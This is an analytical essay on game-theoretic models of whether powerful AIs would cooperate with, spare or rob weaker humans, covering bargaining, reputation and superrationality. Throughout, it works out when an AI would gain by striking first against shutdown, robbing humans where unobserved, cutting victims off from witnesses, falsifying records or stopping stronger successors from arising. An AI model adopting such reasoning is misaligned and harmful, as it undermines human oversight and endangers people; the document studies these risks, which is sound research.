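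Collusion would probably be harder in practice than in this calculation, which assumes that every AI notices undercutting at once and that they all agree on the cartel rate. AIs with very different designs might also struggle to coordinate, which is why Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, proposes building AIs with a wide range of architectures.

Thompson answers that collusion only moves people from the second situation to the third, where the AIs' interest in human output still protects them. This seems right if the cartel controls how much each member takes, but otherwise people may do worse than under a single ruler. Suppose two AIs tax the same people, and each chooses the share that is best for itself given what the other takes. Each then takes a third. Output falls to about 33, each AI collects about 11, and people keep about 11, less than half of what the cartel would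 have left them. With nine such AIs, people keep 1. Rivalry therefore helps people when they can choose between AIs but hurts them when several AIs can rob the same people. Thompson avoids this problem in his second model by giving each AI a monopoly on theft in its own area.

### Giving AIs something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mainly concerns an earlier stage, when AIs have roughly human abilities and the law can still constrain them to some extent. At present, an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the state will back the company. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first.

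Their model is a prisoner's dilemma between "humans" and "AIs". Each side either attacks, trying to disempower the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening an AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be switched off doesn't help much either, because humans can't credibly promise to honour it as AIs grow more capable, and the right benefits one side only at the other's expense. A treaty in which both sides promise not to destroy each other is no better, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

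They instead recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. For example, humans might provide computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. An attack would then end a long series of profitable deals.

In their figures, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000, so trade has to be worth at least that much to each side in total, or 200 a round at δ = 0.9. Peace is then an equilibrium. But if trade adds value only when neither side attacks, mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. Each side therefore also needs some confidence that the other will choose peace.

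The proposal may do more for Thompson's first situation than for the others. A fine or a cap on computing power deters an AI only if it has money or computing power of its own. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point, arguing that once AIs own things, the law can impose duties on them and punish violations. They also think comparative advantage could keep humans useful for much longer than many people expect. But they set aside "high-power" AIs, which could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. A human court could not enforce anyone's property rights against those AIs.

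### When one side is getting stronger

An AI may pass from the stage that Salib and Goldstein describe to the one that Thompson describes, and this could prevent a bargain even while one is still possible. Goldstein explains why with a standard model of war. An AI and humans dispute a pot worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of the pot. By fighting, the AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) and humans (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to less than 1, so some division is always better for both than war. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, both sides prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6.

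War can still happen if the two sides disagree about *p*, which Goldstein thinks is especially likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. It can also happen when both know that *p* is about to change. Suppose there is a new pot in each of ten rounds, a war settles who gets all the remaining pots, and the AI's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9 after the first round. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.4 of each pot, or 4 in total. Both sides would do better by splitting every pot equally, which would give each of them 5. But after the jump, the AI could expect 0.72 of each remaining pot by fighting, so it would leave humans no more than 0.28. Even if it gave them the whole first pot, they could count on at most 3.52 in total, so they do better by attacking immediately. An AI that foresees this may attack first.

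No promise solves the problem, because the AI can break it once it is stronger. The danger is greatest when power shifts suddenly. Goldstein expects AI to cause such shifts, since new abilities can appear without warning and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. He cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining, and he recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. He also recommends more trade, arguing that a rising power that benefits from a relationship has less reason to renegotiate it.

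However, some trades themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of a deal that lets AIs improve themselves a little, which also makes them a little stronger. Paying AIs in computing power, as in Salib and Goldstein's example, could have the same effect. Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that AIs would use their rights to gain power, but argue that this is less likely than it seems, and that where the rights make any difference, the expected effect is good.

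Goldstein's model is meant for AIs about as powerful as humans. A far more powerful AI would lose very little by going to war with humans, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. If *p* is 0.99 and *d* is 0.01, a peaceful bargain still exists, but it gives humans only 1% to 2% of the pot.

In Thompson's third model, human output is worth as much to the ruling AI in the hundredth period as in the second. If both sides instead know when machines will take over all work, the AI has no reason to leave people anything in the last period before that date. People foresee this and produce no surplus in that period. The AI therefore loses nothing by taking everything in the period before, which people can also foresee. By the same reasoning, the AI has no reason for restraint in any earlier period, including the first. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this, but the AI then has to discount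 its future income by the chance that human work will soon be worthless.

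## Reputation among the strong: the donation game

Once human work is worthless to every AI, B loses nothing when A robs the community. But B might still respond if AIs choose whom to help by reputation. Even a very capable AI could need things from its peers, such as spare computing power after an accident or warning of an attack, and they might refuse to help an AI that robs the weak. Game theorists call this indirect reciprocity, where cooperation lasts because third parties help those with a good reputation.

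Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game. Two members of a large population meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, where *b* is larger than *c*. The two never meet again, so any return to the donor has to come from somebody else. This could help the weak, because the donor's decision doesn't depend on whether the recipient can repay. In direct dealings, A stopped cooperating once the community had too little to give back.

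### How much others need to know

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) asked how well informed the third parties have to be. In their simplest model, a player has a good image if it helped the last time it was a donor, and a bad image if it refused. Defectors never help, while discriminators help everyone except recipients they know to have a bad image. A donor knows a recipient's image with probability *q*.

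Suppose that A is a donor and everyone else is a discriminator. Helping costs A *c* now. When A is next a recipient, the donor knows A's image with probability *q*, and in that case A receives *b* if it helped and nothing if it refused. A donor who doesn't know A's image helps either way. Helping therefore adds *qb* to what A can expect from its next turn as a recipient, and it pays when *qb* > *c*, or

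*q* > *c*/*b*.

This assumes one turn as a recipient for each turn as a donor, which is right on average if the game is long. If there is only a probability *w* of another round, and A is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each, A can expect *w*/(2 − *w*) turns as a recipient before its next turn as a donor. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.9, that raises the threshold for *q* from 20% to about 24%.

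Like tit-for-tat, discrimination has trouble spreading when it is rare. With the same numbers, and even if everyone's image is public, discriminators do better than defectors only once they make up about 24% of the population. Below that, a good image brings them too little help to make up for what they give up by helping others.

Group size also affects cooperation. In one set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act. Cooperative strategies had an average share of 90% in populations of 20, 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100, because a smaller fraction of a larger population had seen any given act. If there were only a handful of superintelligences, their small number might help sustain cooperation.

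Cooperation also rose and fell in the simulations. When almost everyone helps, players who help unconditionally do as well as discriminators, who check reputations first. The share of unconditional helpers can then drift upwards until too few discriminators remain to keep defectors out. Among AIs, a long period of good behaviour could make them less ready to punish in the same way.

### Image scoring and standing

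This model uses image scoring, a rule under which a player's reputation depends only on whether it helped. Its weakness is that a discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad image. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and public images, A saves 1 by refusing the defector but then loses help worth 5. A would rather help the defector, and so would everyone else, so no one punishes defectors.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) make a more general point in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. A recipient's image has no effect on the donor's own future, so a donor has reason to treat good and bad recipients differently only if it is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Mistakes make things worse, because one accidental refusal gives a player a bad image, the next donor refuses that player and gets a bad image too, and so on. *A tale of two defectors* shows that image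 scoring cannot support cooperation once players make errors, but a rule called standing can.

Under the standing rule, refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is justified and doesn't damage the donor's own reputation. The table compares image scoring with the simplest version of standing and two stricter rules. Each cell gives the donor's new reputation.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
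|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, give two conditions that explain why the repair works. The reputation a donor gains by helping a good recipient must be worth more than *c*. The reputation gained by helping a bad recipient must be worth less than *c*, or donors will help defectors. Under image scoring, helping gains a reputation worth *b* in both cases, so *b* would have to be both larger and smaller than *c*. Under simple standing, helping a good recipient gains a reputation worth *b* and helping a bad one gains nothing, so both conditions hold.

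Simple standing and stern judging are two of the "leading eight", a set that the biologists Ohtsuki and Iwasa found by a systematic search. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a population that adopts any of the eight cooperates almost all the time. Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, later tested 4,096 combinations of rules for acting and judging. The same eight had the highest payoffs among the stable combinations, and under all of them a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation.

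Standing requires much more information than image scoring. To judge whether B was right to refuse C, A has to know C's standing, which depends on how C treated D and on whether D deserved that treatment.

### Adding recipients who can never repay

In all these models, every player is sometimes a donor. Suppose instead that the strong agents also meet weak communities that can never help them. Suppose too that the strong adopt a wider rule, under which an agent keeps its good standing only if it helps peers in good standing and leaves the weak alone.

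Say that peers' help is worth 5 to A in each round, helping a peer costs it 1, and sparing the weak costs it another 1 in forgone loot. Each round counts 0.9 as much as the one before. While A is in good standing it earns 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 a round. If it loses its reputation for good, it gets no help, gives none, and earns 0. The future it would lose is worth

3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 27.

A gains 1 by robbing the weak this round. If *o* is the chance that its peers find out, A does better by sparing the weak when 27*o* > 1, so *o* only has to exceed 1/27, or about 3.7%. This is by far the most encouraging result so far for a party with nothing to offer. All four conditions hold without any contribution from the weak.

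It also depends heavily on the numbers, as the next table shows. Each row changes one thing in the example.

| Change | A's loss if seen | Sparing the weak pays if the chance of being seen exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3.7% |
| One round of good conduct restores A's reputation | 4.5 | 22% |
| Peers' help is worth 2.5 | 4.5 | 22% |
| Each round counts 0.5 as much as the last | 3 | 33% |
| Sparing the weak costs 3 | 9 | 33% |
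| A can make a single seizure worth 100 | 27 | no chance is high enough |

The second row is close to Nowak and Sigmund's threshold of *c*/*b*, which is 20% here. It is slightly higher because the help that A loses comes a round later. Most of the favorable result in the first row therefore comes from assuming that a lost reputation never recovers. But under each of the leading eight, a bad agent becomes good again by helping a good one.

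The last row is worse for the humans. A gains from a seizure worth 100 even if everyone is certain to see it, because its peers can take away at most 27 by withholding help. Withholding help would deter A if that help were worth more than about 13 a round, or if A were patient enough to value each round at more than 0.97 of the one before. Otherwise, its peers would also have to attack A and do at least another 73 worth of damage. So reputation may stop A from skimming a few chips every year but not from taking the factory. This is the reverse of Thompson's result for an AI that humans can still punish, in which the humans deter large thefts and let small ones go.

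### When nobody sees

An average chance of discovery above the 3.7% threshold may not stop A from robbing the weak, because A can choose when to act. Suppose that half of its opportunities carry a 10% chance of discovery and the other half a 1% chance. The average is 5.5%, yet A still gains by taking every opportunity of the second kind. The average is therefore a poor guide to how A behaves in remote places or behind encrypted systems. A has no reason for restraint there unless it has a disposition that holds when nobody is looking, or suspects that a stronger agent is secretly watching.

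Other AIs may also find crimes against the weak harder to detect than crimes against peers. When A refuses to help B, B knows and can tell the others. When A robs a human community, the victims know, but this harms A only if they can reach an AI whose help A wants and convince it. A therefore has an interest in cutting off their communication with other AIs.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta studied what happens when cheating can go unnoticed. In their model, players judge an unseen cheat as though the cheat had followed the rule. An honest population resists cheating only if the chance of discovery exceeds a threshold, which is again *c*/*b*. Below that, cheating spreads until nobody helps anyone, whichever of the leading eight rules the population started with. Existing cheating makes further cheating more attractive. Under four of the eight rules, the required chance of discovery is *c*/(*b*(1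 − *p*)), where *p* is how often others already cheat. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, it is 20% in an honest population and 40% in one where players cheat half the time, because a good reputation brings less help when others often refuse to honour it. They mention a human case, the Yámana of Patagonia, who shared food widely but sometimes cheated when they had caught something easy to hide.

Kim and Murase seem to contradict this. They find that the chance of being seen makes no difference if unseen acts leave players' reputations unchanged. Suppose others see one act in ten. A reputation then lasts ten rounds on average instead of one, so the help that depends on it is worth 50 instead of 5. Each act has only a one-in-ten chance of being seen, so the average amount at stake is still 5, as it is when others see every act.

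The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about what players infer when they see nothing. In Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's model, a player caught cheating can repair its reputation at its next honest act, whereas in Kim and Murase's it has to wait until someone sees it behave well. Kim and Murase note that the effect also depends on players remaining in the game for long enough. If each round counts only 0.9 as much as the last, the chance of being seen matters again, although with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1 it only has to exceed about 3%.

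The result is less favourable if reputations fade. Kim and Murase use a model from *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) in which a recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown. Full cooperation then requires players to help strangers as well as those they know to be good, and it is stable only if *qb* > *c*. Kim and Murase find that punishment can relax this condition. If players can give up *α* to inflict a loss of *β* on someone with a bad reputation, full cooperation is stable if *q*(*b* + *β*) exceeds both *c* and *α*. With *b* = 5, *c* = 1, *β* = 4 and *α* = 0.5, the required *q* falls from 20% to about 11%.

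If players often get bad reputations by mistake, or often fail to help when they meant to, punishment becomes so frequent that everyone can end up worse off than if no one had cooperated. Punishment works better when the problem is that defectors escape notice. For A's peers, the main danger is probably missing a robbery rather than imagining one, so punishment might be useful if someone is willing to carry it out.

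### When agents disagree or keep poor records

So far, everyone has agreed about everyone else's reputation. In that case, moderate noise is not a serious problem. For simple standing and stern judging, Kim and Murase report that *b*/*c* has to exceed

1/((1 − 2*μ*)(1 − *μ*ᵢ)(1 − *ε*)),

where *μ* is the rate at which players get the wrong reputation, *μ*ᵢ is the rate at which intended help fails, and *ε* is the rate at which a refusal passes for help. If all three are 10%, *b* has to be only about 1.5 times *c*.

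Private opinions are much more fragile. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) describes three players who all start with good reputations. The second helps the first, but the third misreads this and decides the second is bad. The third then refuses to help the second and considers the refusal justified. The other two still think the second is good, so they decide the third is bad. The single misreading has now caused two disagreements, each of which can cause more.

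Fujimoto and Ohtsuki checked all sixteen rules for judging a donor by its action and the recipient's reputation. Stern judging, which does very well when reputations are public, fails when they are private. Errors build up until everyone considers half the population good, more or less at random, and defectors fare no worse than anyone else. Simple standing can survive because any action toward a bad recipient counts as good, which leaves less to disagree about. With a 10% error rate, it is stable when *b* is three times *c*, but not when the ratio is 1.1 or less, or 20 or more. The rule that everyone is bad is stable at any error rate and any ratio.

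AIs might avoid this by sharing logs or keeping a common ledger. In their later review, *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) suggest that gossip could bring people's opinions into agreement, but add that it can also spread false rumours. A would have the same incentive to falsify a ledger. It could also dispute the meaning of an accurate one, for example by claiming that it took the solar farms as payment for a debt. Kim and Murase cite work showing that if each act has only one witness, so that opinions become independent, no rule can keep a uniform population cooperating.

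Simpler records would leave less room for dispute, but, as with image scoring, justified refusals would count against the agents that make them. Clark and colleagues analyse records that contain only the number of times an agent has defected. Two agents cooperate if both have fewer than a set number of defections. Such a record cannot distinguish refusing a robber from robbing.

Whether this works depends on the payoffs. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and *l* the extra loss from cooperating with a defector, with the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection counted as 1. Clark and colleagues prove that their scheme sustains cooperation among long-lived agents with little noise only if *g* < *l*/(1 + *l*). The donation game never meets this condition because *g* and *l* are always equal. The earlier table of A and B's seizures doesn't meet it either,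 with *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5. Cooperation does better when an agent gives up much less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, as when animals mob a predator together. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 2.5, up to about 71% of the population can cooperate.

Agents also have to learn which rule their peers are using. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives the example of a rule under which helping is good or bad depending on the recipient's standing, which an agent modelling its opponents has to infer from their behaviour. But punishment rarely happens when it works well, so an AI may never see anyone lose help for robbing the weak. It would then have little evidence that anyone would, and may conclude that its peers don't care.

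### A rule that ignores the weak

The strong agents might do better under a narrower rule, where they judge each other only by how they treat their peers. A still receives help worth 5 and gives up 1 to help others, but it no longer has to spare the weak. A and every other strong agent would then gain 4 a round instead of 3, or 40 instead of 30 over the whole future.

The narrower rule is just as stable. An agent that refuses to help a peer saves 1 now and loses 4 × 9 = 36 if the others find out. An agent that spares the weak gives up 1 each round and gets nothing in return. A lone enforcer, which refuses to help AIs that rob the weak, does worst. Its peers consider those AIs in good standing, so they treat the refusal as unjustified and stop helping the enforcer.

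Standing therefore settles who will punish but not what counts as an offence. Knowing that the strong care about reputation is not enough to tell whether they will protect humans or rob them. What counts as an offence is a question of relevance, one of the four conditions. The formulas for observation don't help with it, because under the narrower rule A could rob the community in front of every other AI and lose nothing.

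Even if the strong began with the wider rule, it might not last. They would all gain by abandoning it together, though none would gain by doing so alone, and AIs that can negotiate with one another might be able to coordinate this. If groups of AIs followed different rules, the groups with the narrower rule would also have a third more income to invest in growth.

Under standing, a rule from the donation game, an agent that fails to help others loses its good reputation, and others can then refuse to help it without losing theirs. If the wider rule worked the same way, a community too poor to help anyone might also look just like a defector. The rule would need an exception for those who can't help. The strong would have to agree on who qualified, and they would have a motive to be strict.

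The wider rule may be better for the strong if robbing the weak also harms other strong agents, for instance if B buys chips from the community that A robs. Suppose such robberies reduce each strong agent's payoff by an average of *x* a round. The narrower rule then leaves each with 4 − *x*, so the strong do better under the wider rule whenever *x* is more than 1. This would protect only communities whose work still matters to somebody.

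The line between weak and strong may also be unclear. If A robs an agent of middling power, some of A's peers may see an attack on an equal and others may see nothing wrong. Such disagreements are dangerous when opinions are private, and a rule against robbing anyone would avoid them. Strong agents might also want protection in case they become weak, or treat cruelty to the weak as a sign that an agent can't be trusted. History could matter too, since AIs that enter a society where the rule against robbing anyone is already in force have no reason to break it on their own.

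A minority that cares about the weak could also help protect them. Suppose a share *m* of A's peers permanently refuse to help any AI they know robs the weak, while the rest follow the narrower rule. Once A's robberies are known, it loses 5*m* a round in help but saves 1 by continuing to rob. If robbery is certain to be discovered, A does better by sparing the weak when 9(5*m* − 1) > 1, which requires *m* to be above about 22%. A fairly small minority could therefore protect the humans from everyone else. But its members would have to accept being seen by the majority as lone enforcers, which they would probably do only if they valued human welfare for its own sake.

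### How inequality can spread intolerance

A rule can go further than ignoring the weak and penalise anyone who helps them. *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations* (Martinez-Vaquero, 2023) models how this might spread. The population is divided into two groups that play the donation game under one of the leading eight rules. Tolerant players apply the rule equally to everyone. Intolerant players consider everyone in the other group bad and refuse to help them. They also consider anyone who helps the other group bad, and anyone who refuses good.

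The groups can differ in wealth. A player short of resources sometimes fails to help when it meant to, and this usually damages its reputation as a deliberate refusal would. Martinez-Vaquero measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when both groups are equally well off. He set *b* at twice *c* and tested whether a few intolerant players could spread among tolerant ones, and the reverse.

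Tolerant populations that could keep intolerance out when wealth was equal generally became vulnerable to it as inequality grew, even if total wealth stayed the same. Intolerance broke out most easily in poor minorities. Once it had taken over one group, it almost always spread to the other, especially if the first group was the majority. After both groups had become intolerant, no change in wealth or inequality could bring tolerance back.

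One of Martinez-Vaquero's examples comes close to the position of a weaker party. The richer group has 70% of the population, the Gini coefficient is 0.3, and only the richer group has become intolerant. At the overall level of scarcity he used there, his formulas imply that the rich always have the means to help and the poor never do. Under stern versions of the rule, members of the poor minority are about three times as willing to help the intolerant rich as to help one another, because under the rule their own people, who never manage to help anyone, deserve less.

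Two of the leading eight rules resist intolerance whatever the distribution of wealth. Under both, agents in bad standing can recover only by helping someone in good standing. Under the other six, redistributing wealth can prevent intolerance if it makes the groups more equal and comes early enough. In some cases it still works after one group has become intolerant, but never after both have.

The comparison with AIs and humans is loose. Players in the model differ in wealth but not in their power to take things by force, and intolerance tends to begin among the poor rather than the strong. Martinez-Vaquero also worked out only whether newcomers can start to spread, not the population's final mix, and assumed that redistribution costs nothing. But the model gives a reason to doubt that a rule protecting everyone would survive a growing gap in wealth just because it was there first. If AIs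 came to think badly of any AI that helped humans, B would lose its reputation by defending the community against A.

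## A succession of ever stronger civilisations

The strong agents in the donation game judged one another, and all did better under a rule that ignored the weak. An agent that expects something stronger to overtake it would instead like a rule that protects the weak, because it may one day be weak itself. This suggests a version of the golden rule in which each agent treats weaker ones as it hopes stronger ones will treat it.

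Suppose civilisation B discovers civilisation A, which can't retaliate. (The letters now run in order of strength, so A is the weaker party and B might be a superintelligence.) If B exploits A, B gets 3 and A gets 0. If B spares A, each gets 2. If this were the only meeting, B would have no reason to spare A. Then C, which is stronger still, discovers B and must choose whether to exploit or spare it. Later D discovers C, and so on. The table shows each civilisation's total if they all behave the same way.

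| Position in the chain | All exploit | All spare |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0 | 2 |
| Anywhere in the middle | 3 | 4 |
| Strongest | 3 | 2 |

In a succession of civilisations A, B and C, each stronger than the last, only the strongest prefers that they all exploit the weaker ones. But B can't decide what the others do, so it has a reason to spare A only if C's treatment of B depends on whether B spares A. The proposed rule is that each civilisation treats the next weaker one at least as well as that one treated those weaker still.

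### What B risks by exploiting A

Let *s* be the chance that a stronger civilisation comes, knows what B did, and acts on it. In that case, B gets 2 from the later meeting if it spared A and nothing if it didn't. In every other case, B's record makes no difference. Sparing A therefore costs B 1 now and brings in 2*s* later on average, so it pays when

2*s* > 1, or *s* > 1/2.

This is demanding because *s* is the product of three probabilities. If each is 75%, *s* is only 42% and B exploits A. Each has to be about 80% for B to hold back.

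The threshold is one half only because B loses twice as much from being exploited as it gains from exploiting A. If the gain is *g* and the loss is *L*, the threshold is *g*/*L*. Supporters of the argument think *L* could be enormous, since an AI that meets a stronger, hostile one may lose everything. If *L* is a thousand times *g*, *s* only has to exceed 0.1%. But their argument is weaker if the loss is far in the future. An agent that values each year at 0.999 of the one before counts a loss 10,000 years away at about 1/22,000 of its size.

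B may also be able to lower *s* itself. An AI strong enough to stop anyone from building its successor could rob the humans and then make sure that C never exists. Apart from this problem, successive generations of AI on Earth suit the argument well, because the next one might arrive soon and be able to read the logs.

### Would C carry out the threat?

The argument's supporters claim that the rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by breaking it, even after somebody else has. The rule as stated fails this report's own check, given below.

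Suppose B has exploited A, and C now discovers B. The rule allows C to exploit B, which brings C 3 instead of 2. But D will later look at how C treated B, and if D follows the same rule to the letter, it will exploit C for exploiting B. C is then in the position B was in earlier. If *s* is above one half, the threat of exploitation would be strong enough to deter B, but the same threat deters C from exploiting B. B can foresee this, so it exploits A and expects to get away with it. If *s* is below one half, C exploits B whatever B did, so B again has no reason to spare A.

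At exactly one half, C would be indifferent, so it could treat guilty and innocent civilisations differently. Clark and colleagues found the same dependence on an exact value when they studied simple records in the donation game.

Standing repairs the rule because D doesn't blame C for exploiting a robber, so C can take 3 from a guilty B and keep its good name. As long as *s* is above one half, C still spares an innocent B, which gives B a reason to stay innocent. However, as in the donation game, D has to know the history behind C's act. C also gains 1 more from a guilty B than from an innocent one, so it has a motive to find B guilty. Only D could give B redress, and D may not arrive for a million years.

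Universal exploitation is also an equilibrium. The argument's supporters expect civilisations to move to the better equilibrium, because once enough of them adopt the protective rule, the others have reason to adapt. But people usually adapt to a new convention by encountering it repeatedly. A civilisation may meet a stronger one only once, and it may not survive the meeting.

### An agent that knows it is the strongest

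If a civilisation is certain that nothing stronger exists, *s* is zero and it exploits whomever it finds. This affects more than its immediate victims, because weaker civilisations can work out that it will.

Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1 and every civilisation knows its own. Each expects one visitor, whose strength is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. With the original payoffs, any civilisation above 0.5 exploits the weak, because it has less than a 50% chance of meeting a superior. A civilisation at 0.3 knows that visitors above 0.5 will exploit it whatever it has done. Only visitors between 0.3 and 0.5 might reward good conduct, and it has only a 20% chance of meeting one. It therefore exploits the weak too, and by the same reasoning so does every other civilisation. A larger *L* lowers the threshold but doesn't prevent this. If the threshold is 1% instead of 50%, civilisations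 above 0.99 have no reason for restraint, which removes the reason for those above 0.98, and so on down to zero.

The argument holds if strength has no known ceiling, so that even the strongest civilisation sees a good enough chance that a stronger one exists and reasons as it does. It also holds if no civilisation knows where it ranks, which is what the argument's defenders usually rely on. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and the Earth only about 4.5 billion, so other civilisations could have had a head start of up to nine billion years. To be sure that it was the strongest, an AI would first have to explain why it sees no sign of them, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

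But some of the possible explanations would also remove an AI's reason for restraint. If it came to believe that intelligent life is extremely rare, or that the expansion of the universe keeps civilisations permanently out of one another's reach, it would have little to fear from C.

### Powers that may already be watching

B doesn't have to wait for C if a stronger power already exists. *The Alpha Omega Theorem*, an essay from 2017, sets out an argument meant for a new superintelligence. In the weak form of the argument, there is some chance that a benevolent superintelligence already dominates the universe, and in the strong form this is more likely than not. The conclusion is that the newcomer should align its goals with those of the older power, because working against them is futile.

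The older power might be an alien AI or somebody running a simulation in which the newcomer lives. Bostrom uses the term "anthropic capture" for when the second possibility leads an AI to try to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Estimates of how likely any of this is are mostly guesswork. If aliens, time travellers and simulators each have a 50% chance of existing, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them exists is 87.5%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 14%.

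It is even harder to tell what such a power would want. The essay infers goodwill from the fact that humans exist, since a dominant power that objected to them could have removed them. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, human misery shows that the power wants humans to be miserable, so nobody should try to help them. The essay's author answered that the direction of change is better evidence, and that human progress points to a benevolent power. Even if that is right, an AI that has started to rob humans without consequence could infer that the power doesn't mind.

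Another commenter suggested that the simulators might be trying to develop a paperclip-making AI that human moral arguments *can't* sway. Possibilities like this one weaken the case even if they are unlikely. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a hidden power would punish B for exploiting A, and *q*₂ the chance that it would punish B just as severely for sparing A. Sparing A then pays when

(*q*₁ − *q*₂)*L* > *g*.

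If *L* is a thousand times *g*, *q*₁ must exceed *q*₂ by more than 0.1 percentage points. For example, a 1% chance of punishment for exploiting A isn't enough if the chance of punishment for sparing it is 0.95%.

One reply in the same discussion gives a reason why the two chances might differ. AI developers already test systems in artificial environments, so an AI might reasonably suspect that it is being tested to see whether it will turn violent against its creators. A separate comment supposes that the test is of obedience to the AI's creator. A paperclip maximiser would then probably spend about 1% of its resources on human goals to avoid being turned off. That might be plenty for humans, but an AI expecting this test would have no reason to protect weaker parties it didn't think were its creators.

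Punishment could also come too late. If the stronger power is billions of years away, as another commenter noted, an AI that wants to cause suffering could cause a great deal of it before anyone intervened.

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) makes a more guarded case that humans and their AIs may have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect the norms of a "cosmic host", meaning whatever entities' preferences dominate at the largest scale. He doesn't claim to know the norms. His examples of how they might weigh different interests include one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of free energy, and more votes for the more powerful. Either of the last two could leave the weak with almost no say. Bostrom adds that simulators may be unable to intervene without defeating the purpose of their simulation, which would leave them with no leverage while it runs.

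An essay from early 2026, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, distinguishes between norms and domination. A norm persists because several parties expect one another to comply. Domination occurs when a single power can impose a rule with negligible effort, and weaker civilisations then get whatever that power happens to want. The essay also notes that even civilisations in contact may be able to check only what happens near their shared border. A community deep inside B's territory might therefore have no outside witnesses.

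### When no one has to find out

The argument so far requires a stronger power to learn what B did. A more radical version drops this requirement. B's choice could matter to B without anyone seeing it, if it is *evidence* of how stronger civilisations choose.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Twenty people receive the same letter and have to answer C or D without talking to one another. Answering C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while answering D gives the person who answers $5. Whatever the others do, each person gets more by answering D. But they get only $5 each if everyone answers D, and $38 each if everyone answers C.

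Now suppose the letter adds that the organiser chose these twenty participants because they think alike about such problems. Someone who answers C can then expect more of the others to answer C than if she had answered D, even though her answer doesn't affect theirs. Oesterheld concludes that she should answer C.

He then arranges the players in what he calls a donation ladder. Each can give $5 to the next player down or keep $2, and nobody knows their own position. Benefits only flow downwards, so nobody can repay or punish the player above. But a player who gives has reason to think that the player above, who faces the same choice and thinks in the same way, will give too. In another example, the leader of an advanced civilisation discovers a primitive one, and advisers recommend destroying it for its resources. The leader has good reason to refuse if other civilisations' decisions correlate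 strongly enough with the leader's own.

The required strength of the correlation is easy to work out for B. Let *a* be the chance that a stronger civilisation comes. Let Δ be the chance that it spares B given that B spares A, minus the chance that it spares B given that B exploits A. Following Oesterheld's formula for two players, sparing A pays when

2*a*Δ > 1.

This is the earlier condition, except that Δ replaces the chance that C knows B's record and acts on it. If each civilisation is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, Δ is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and B spares A if *a* is above 83%.

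Secrecy doesn't help B here, which is a clear advantage over reputation. If B robs A where nobody can see, the robbery is still evidence that stronger civilisations do the same to those in B's position. Nobody needs to verify good conduct either. *Invitation to comment on a draft*, a post announcing the paper, compares this to playing against a copy of oneself, where it is enough to know beforehand that the copy reasons similarly.

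However, an agent that considers only the effects of its actions will reject this reasoning. B's choice doesn't change C's, and whatever C does, B gets 1 more by exploiting A. Even an agent that accepts the reasoning needs the correlation to be strong, and a civilisation that can cross galaxies may reason very differently from one that can't. Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little between agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. The same would probably be true of rival AIs that had watched each other for years. Later work calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists research on it up to 2025 but describes it as not currently a priority for the Center.

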